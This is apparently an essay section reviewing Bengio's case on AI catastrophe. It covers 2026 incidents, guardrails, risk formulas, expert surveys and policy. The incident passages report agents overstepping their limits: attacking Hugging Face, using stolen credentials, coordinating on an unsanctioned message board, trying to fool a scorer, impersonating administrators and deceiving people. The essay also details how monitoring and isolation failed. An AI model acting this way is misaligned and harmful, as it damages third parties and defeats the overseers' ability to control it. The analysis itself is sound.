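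AI systems may have the same weakness. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested how language models judge risks when given a business mandate. The models identified the same risks with or without a profit objective, but when given one, they found reasons to dismiss the risks and rated the same evidence as less severe. This happened even when the mandate included a warning that missing a real risk would be costly. A company that relied on such a model for safety advice could get analysis biased toward what it already wanted to believe.

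### Competition

Bengio's last mechanism is selection across many AI systems. Thousands of researchers, engineers and hackers make small changes to AI designs and prompts, and people copy whatever performs best. He expects this to favor more autonomous systems, because they can act to gather information and they learn faster. This process can produce an AI that escapes control without anyone wanting one, as long as each company or army prefers an agent slightly more capable than its rival's.

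However, people select which AIs to use, and they can select for obedience. A business will not knowingly buy an agent that attacks its customers. This protects people only against misbehavior they notice, so the strength of Bengio's argument depends on how well they can detect it.

### The incidents of 2026

When Bengio published the essays, his evidence for these mechanisms came mostly from theory, toy examples and the behavior of companies and people. Some later evidence on self-preservation comes from experiments in which a model is given information that a new version will replace it. An obvious weakness of these experiments is that the researchers write the scenario and may leave the model few options besides self-preservation, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may just be continuing a familiar plot. Striking individual transcripts also provide little evidence of how often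 the behavior occurs.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had scripted the attack. The test measured how well the agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw, and its instructions said that any other approach would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

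The agents already had a way to produce answers. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them, and most were looking for information that would help them fool it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, using credentials from a system the agents had broken into. None alerted a human. This supports Bengio's point, in his reply to the skeptic, that understanding a rule is different from obeying it.

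OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the tests. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the main model was a research prototype that it did not plan to release.

Agents have also coordinated during more ordinary work. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes 18,000 posts that agents made on a German website while retrieving information from the web. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) adds that some impersonated one of the site's administrators.

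Like OpenAI, the government-funded AI Security Institute lost control of agents during a test. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online during the institute's safety evaluation in the UK. According to Moody, the agents created fake human identities and used them for social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or information).

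### How well the incidents fit Bengio's account

In his September essay, Bengio traces unintended dangerous behavior to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which reflects the goals of the people who wrote it. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for solving problems, completing tasks and winning approval. The trained model behaves as if it had goals, and larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to reach them. Rewarding approval leads to flattery, and agents coordinate when their goals overlap. Moody objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. Bengio says that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, and that using them does not relieve developers of responsibility.

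The Hugging Face incident fits the G and S argument in one important respect, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways around a rule. But many of them recognized that they were breaking the rule and had not found a clever reading that allowed their actions, so Baum's description of rules as obstacles fits better than Bengio's image of the lawyer. The attempts to fool the scorer are strong evidence for a form of reward tampering, though the investigators found no sign that the agents had gained control of the scoring by 13 July, the end of the period they studied.

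The evidence on instrumental goals is divided. The agents sought access, credentials and information as means to an end, as Bengio would predict. Yet several volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation in each agent. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists this help for peers among the things she had not expected. Overlapping goals explain some of the cooperation, but agents also helped when they had nothing to gain. One researcher suggested the simpler explanation that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations.

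The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so Bengio's explanation of its origin remains a hypothesis. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyze the transcripts. An incident inside one company's testing program provides little evidence either way about competition or the effects of a great difference in power.

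### Unplugging and isolation

Drawing on work by the researcher Oliver Sourbut, Bengio lists several difficulties with the common suggestion that people can unplug a dangerous AI. The AI might gain power quickly or without anyone noticing, or it might copy itself to other machines. People who depend on its services might also resist a shutdown.

OpenAI's timeline shows how much the second of these matters. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents taking the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, the company took that service offline, and it resumed testing two days later. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The people who could have ordered a shutdown did not realize in time that they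 should, so the agents did not have to resist one.

Isolation also failed, but it was incomplete, because OpenAI had given the agents controlled access to software packages through an internal service. The skeptic in the FAQ proposes an air gap, which would be stricter but less useful to a company that sells agents that work on the internet.

### AI without agency

Bengio's preferred remedy is to build AI with no goals in the world. In the FAQ, he describes a system that only answers questions, by estimating how probable each answer is given the available data. He compares it to an oracle and says he is "quite confident" that a superhuman version could be useful and safe. Without a goal, it would have no reason to seek power or keep itself running.

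Bengio himself raises the main objection, that it would not be hard to write a program, or wrapper, that repeatedly asks the oracle what to do next and carries out the answers. Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT. Bengio therefore concludes that a safe design is not enough and that society must also stop people from using it unsafely.

LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025, calls its version Scientist AI. According to Fortune (2025), it is meant to be a guardrail for AI agents and to give probabilities instead of definitive answers. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he also proposes using it to advance scientific knowledge. As a guardrail, it could estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software could block the action if the chance was too high.

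The guardrail would replace the vague specification S with a judgment about each case, which is an advantage. But an agent under strong pressure to reach G might still search for actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. The guardrail would have to stay accurate despite that search, and it would also have to detect harm that emerges from hundreds of small steps by different agents.

In late 2026 Scientist AI was still a research program, and Bengio's confidence was about what people could build. OpenAI says the guardrails it already uses in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. A fair test of Scientist AI would compare it with those guardrails.

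## How likely a catastrophe is, and whether to act before knowing

How much people should give up to prevent an AI catastrophe depends partly on how likely one is. In the FAQ, Bengio asks readers to estimate the probabilities of four simpler statements and combine them, rather than offering an overall figure himself.

### Four questions and a formula

All four statements assume that society makes no relevant change to its regulations:

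- A: Within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if the AI achieved it.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: If A is true and B or C happens, existing defensive measures will protect people from catastrophe.

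Bengio approximates the risk as:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB)(1 − PC) is the chance that neither B nor C happens, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. The last term is the chance that the defenses fail. Some invented values show how the formula behaves:

| Case | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.75% |
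| Even odds, strong defenses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.75% |
| AI likely, misuse and misalignment unlikely, strong defenses | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.2% |
| The same with weaker defenses | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11.2% |

The result depends heavily on PD, the probability that defenses work. Raising PD from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the risk to a fifth, because the chance that defenses fail drops from 50% to 10%. PD is probably the hardest of the four to estimate, since it depends on how today's defenses would perform against an opponent they have never faced.

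The formula also treats B and C as independent once A is true. If every probability is 50%, the risk would be 12.5% if B and C always happened together and 25% if they never did. They probably overlap, since a society careless enough to allow one is likely to allow the other. The formula may therefore overstate the risk somewhat. Using a single value for D is a cruder simplification, because defenses that stop a lone attacker might fail against a misaligned system that a large company has already connected to its own computers.

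### What restricting access would achieve

Bengio claims that cutting the number of people with access a thousandfold would cut the risk by almost as much, but this depends on how dangerous each user is. Suppose a million people have access, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the AI a catastrophic goal. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With 1,000 users, it is about 0.1%, roughly 630 times lower.

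If each user has a one-in-100,000 chance, PB starts above 99.99% and falls to about 1%, so the same restriction reduces it only about 100-fold. Halving the number of users would still leave PB above 99%, because a million such users are far more than it takes to make an attack nearly certain. Bengio's remark is therefore accurate when PB starts small, but modest restrictions barely reduce PB when it starts high.

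This calculation leaves out C. If PC stays at 50% while PB falls from 63% to 0.1%, the chance of B or C drops only from 82% to 50%. PC might well stay high, because restricting access mainly addresses misuse. The organizations that keep their access would be the large developers, and a large developer's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

### Bengio's own estimate

In July 2023, a few weeks after publishing the FAQ, Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20%, according to ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023). His inputs resemble the poll's. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a chance above 50% that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. These figures give 20% only if the second is 80%. If it is just over 50%, they give about 12.5%.

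The 20% figure is for catastrophe, which in the FAQ includes severe damage to democracy and human rights as well as extinction. Bengio's position does not depend on that figure. He told ABC News that even a 0.1% chance would worry him enough to devote the rest of his life to prevention. According to Fortune, he said in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of such an event was unacceptable.

### Surveys of experts

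In the 2024 essay, Bengio cites a different number, writing that the median AI researcher, as opposed to safety researcher, gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. The number comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In October 2023, they wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, offering most of them $50. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied, including Bengio.

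The 5% is the median of 1,321 answers to a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The answers vary so widely that the median is a poor guide to what any particular researcher believes.

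Wording also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another random group how likely the same outcome was as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI. This is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the median and mean estimates were higher, at 10% and 19.4%. The researchers also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some rare events.

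Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. In *FAQ*, a post on the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good defense against bias, but it makes the figure weaker evidence of expert judgment, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

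The answer can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly modified version of the question to people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer was between 40% and 60% before the event began. Answers from AI systems vary much less. Kauk put the question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, but he thinks they are probably repeating what people have written, including the surveys.

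A newer panel estimated the risk separately for slow and fast AI progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) answered questions in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If progress is slow up to 2030 and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI instead matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up AI research makes the slow scenario harder to believe.

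These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% from 2023, because killing a tenth of humanity is far less severe than extinction, and permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone. But all of them are well above zero, so people who think the risk is negligible disagree with the typical expert in both surveys, although they may still be right.

### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

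LeCun calls any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), though he says one is much less likely than a nuclear catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the criticism more fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases, and no theory yields a probability for it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether they are good at predicting events that have never happened.

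Bengio agrees that no quantitative model exists and that polls alone should not drive policy, but he trusts the 5% "to some extent", much as he would trust economists' combined long-term predictions. He argues that experts' intuitions contain knowledge they cannot fully put into words. The comparison with economists is not very reassuring, because economists can at least check how their earlier predictions turned out.

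Grace has a better answer, which is that every policy depends on some guess about the future. A government that decides to do nothing is implicitly guessing that the risk is small. If the estimates are unreliable, they cannot show that the risk is either small or large. This favors measures that are sensible whether the risk is 1% or 20%, such as testing and better security at AI companies. It gives much less support to measures that are worthwhile only if the high estimates are right.

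### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should act as if God exists, because the possible loss from wrongly disbelieving is infinite. Critics accuse those who worry about AI of similarly using an enormous loss to justify any sacrifice, however improbable the danger. Bengio replies that 5% is not a tiny probability and that his argument does not need an infinite loss, since many finite harms would be bad enough. Ordinary decision theory handles such cases by multiplying the probability of an outcome by the harm it would do.

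The reply works even if 5% is far too high. At 0.1%, the expected loss from extinction is about eight million lives, without counting future generations, and governments take much smaller risks seriously in aviation and medicine. But Bengio weakens his position elsewhere in the same essay when he says extinction deserves special attention, if only to make sure its probability is "infinitesimal". No evidence about a new technology could show that. A government that adopted this standard would have to keep funding precautions however small the risk became, which is the same problem critics see in Pascal's wager.

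The skeptic in the FAQ argues that extinction scenarios are so uncertain that people should basically ignore them. Bengio distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". He says that when a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should work to clarify the details instead of dismissing the scenario. This is a strong argument for research, but it doesn't by itself justify restrictions.

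### Precaution and its costs

Bengio bases his case for restrictions on the precautionary principle, the idea that society should avoid a potentially disastrous action until it has good evidence that the action is safe. In 2024 he wrote that if all countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AGI. Because perfect coordination isn't possible, he also wants a massive effort to make AI controllable.

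Bengio is too quick to say that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. Decision theory involves comparing the harms of all the options, including delay. If AI would help cure diseases, delaying it means that people will die who could have lived. Bengio accepts that the benefits could be immense, but answers that doubling life expectancy is not worth much if it comes with a risk of everyone dying, and that it may be better to cure cancer a bit later. He may be right that the calls for speed often come from very rich people and companies with a financial interest, but cancer patients also have an interest in speed.

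Bengio and his critics disagree about whether to slow AI development. The answer depends on how much the extra time would reduce the risk of extinction, and neither side has a good estimate of that. By a rough calculation, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. A delay that reduced the risk by a full percentage point would then be worthwhile even if it lasted 13 years. If it reduced the risk by only a hundredth of a point, two months would be too long.

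In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani took a position between those who expect superintelligence to transform society and those who want to leave things as they are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they accept that AI's abilities will keep growing quickly and that AI may automate AI research. But they expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organizations change, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. Bengio could support most of this program, but he disagrees with them about how much time there will be. Slow organizational change may well delay the use of AI in hospitals and courts, but it offers less protection against an accident inside an AI company, which uses its newest systems before anyone else does.

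### Political objections

Some campaigners asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it drew attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. He responds that nobody tells climate activists to ignore future sea levels because there are droughts today, and that people concerned about either kind of harm need the same audits and oversight. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. This largely answers the objection for public opinion, but the experiments did not measure how people divide legislators' time and research money, which are more limited than concern.

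Rivalry with China is a harder problem. Many in the West fear that slowing down will let China take the lead and gain a decisive military advantage. Bengio shares the fear of AI in the hands of autocrats and calls the situation a "tragic dilemma". But he argues that both sides have an interest in preventing a rogue AI, since it would endanger them both, and that they can afford to invest in safety as well as capability. Each side would still gain from racing ahead while the other held back, so their shared interest is not enough unless each can check what the other is doing.

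Bengio acknowledges that checking compliance with a treaty is especially difficult for AI, because software is easy to modify and hide. He proposes regulating the hardware instead. Training the most advanced systems takes large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Manufacturers could design those chips so that nobody could conceal them and they would run only code approved by an authority both sides had chosen. He also points out that someone might find a much cheaper way to train AI, and that the chips would be little help if a finished model leaked, since running one is cheap. A country could also keep using chips it had bought before the rules took effect. Hardware checks might still make large violations slow and expensive, which could be enough to preserve a treaty.

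The last danger is that fear of AI could itself lead to tyranny. In the May 2023 essay, Bengio rejects a global dictatorship that watches every citizen second by second. He thinks it would not work, since such a government would care more about keeping power than about preventing catastrophe. His own proposals are milder, but they include registering in person for any internet account that lets its user act online. A democracy could run such a system responsibly and then elect someone who abused it. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Bengio insists on democratic checks for this reason, but his plan works only if those checks survive the technology he is worried about.

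### What Bengio proposed and what governments did

In May 2023 Bengio wrote that a ban on giving autonomy and agency to powerful AI systems, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4", would be a good start. Such a ban would require national laws and international agreements. He also wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and he hoped the danger would motivate governments to reduce inequality, treat mental illness and eventually abolish war, so that fewer people would want to destroy humanity. Abolishing war would take generations, much longer than the timeline he forecast.

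The FAQ contains a more practical program of licensing, audits and tests for dangerous abilities. For the most powerful systems, Bengio proposed neutral international organizations, which he described as a mix of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would keep the code and weights secret and develop safe AI that could help defend against rogue systems. This would remove the commercial race, but it would also concentrate enormous power, and the outcome would depend on who controlled the organizations.

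By December 2026 governments had adopted neither the ban nor international control. Companies now sell autonomous agents far more capable than GPT-4. Governments have made more progress on the practical program. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. On 12 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was the kind of access restriction Bengio had in mind, but one country imposed it alone, after the models had been released.

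Companies have expanded their own safety commitments, but Bengio told Transformer that efforts to reduce the risks were lagging. The institute's median expert gives a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will block or limit an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, the first year in Bengio's forecast range for superhuman AI, and a 50% chance by 2030.
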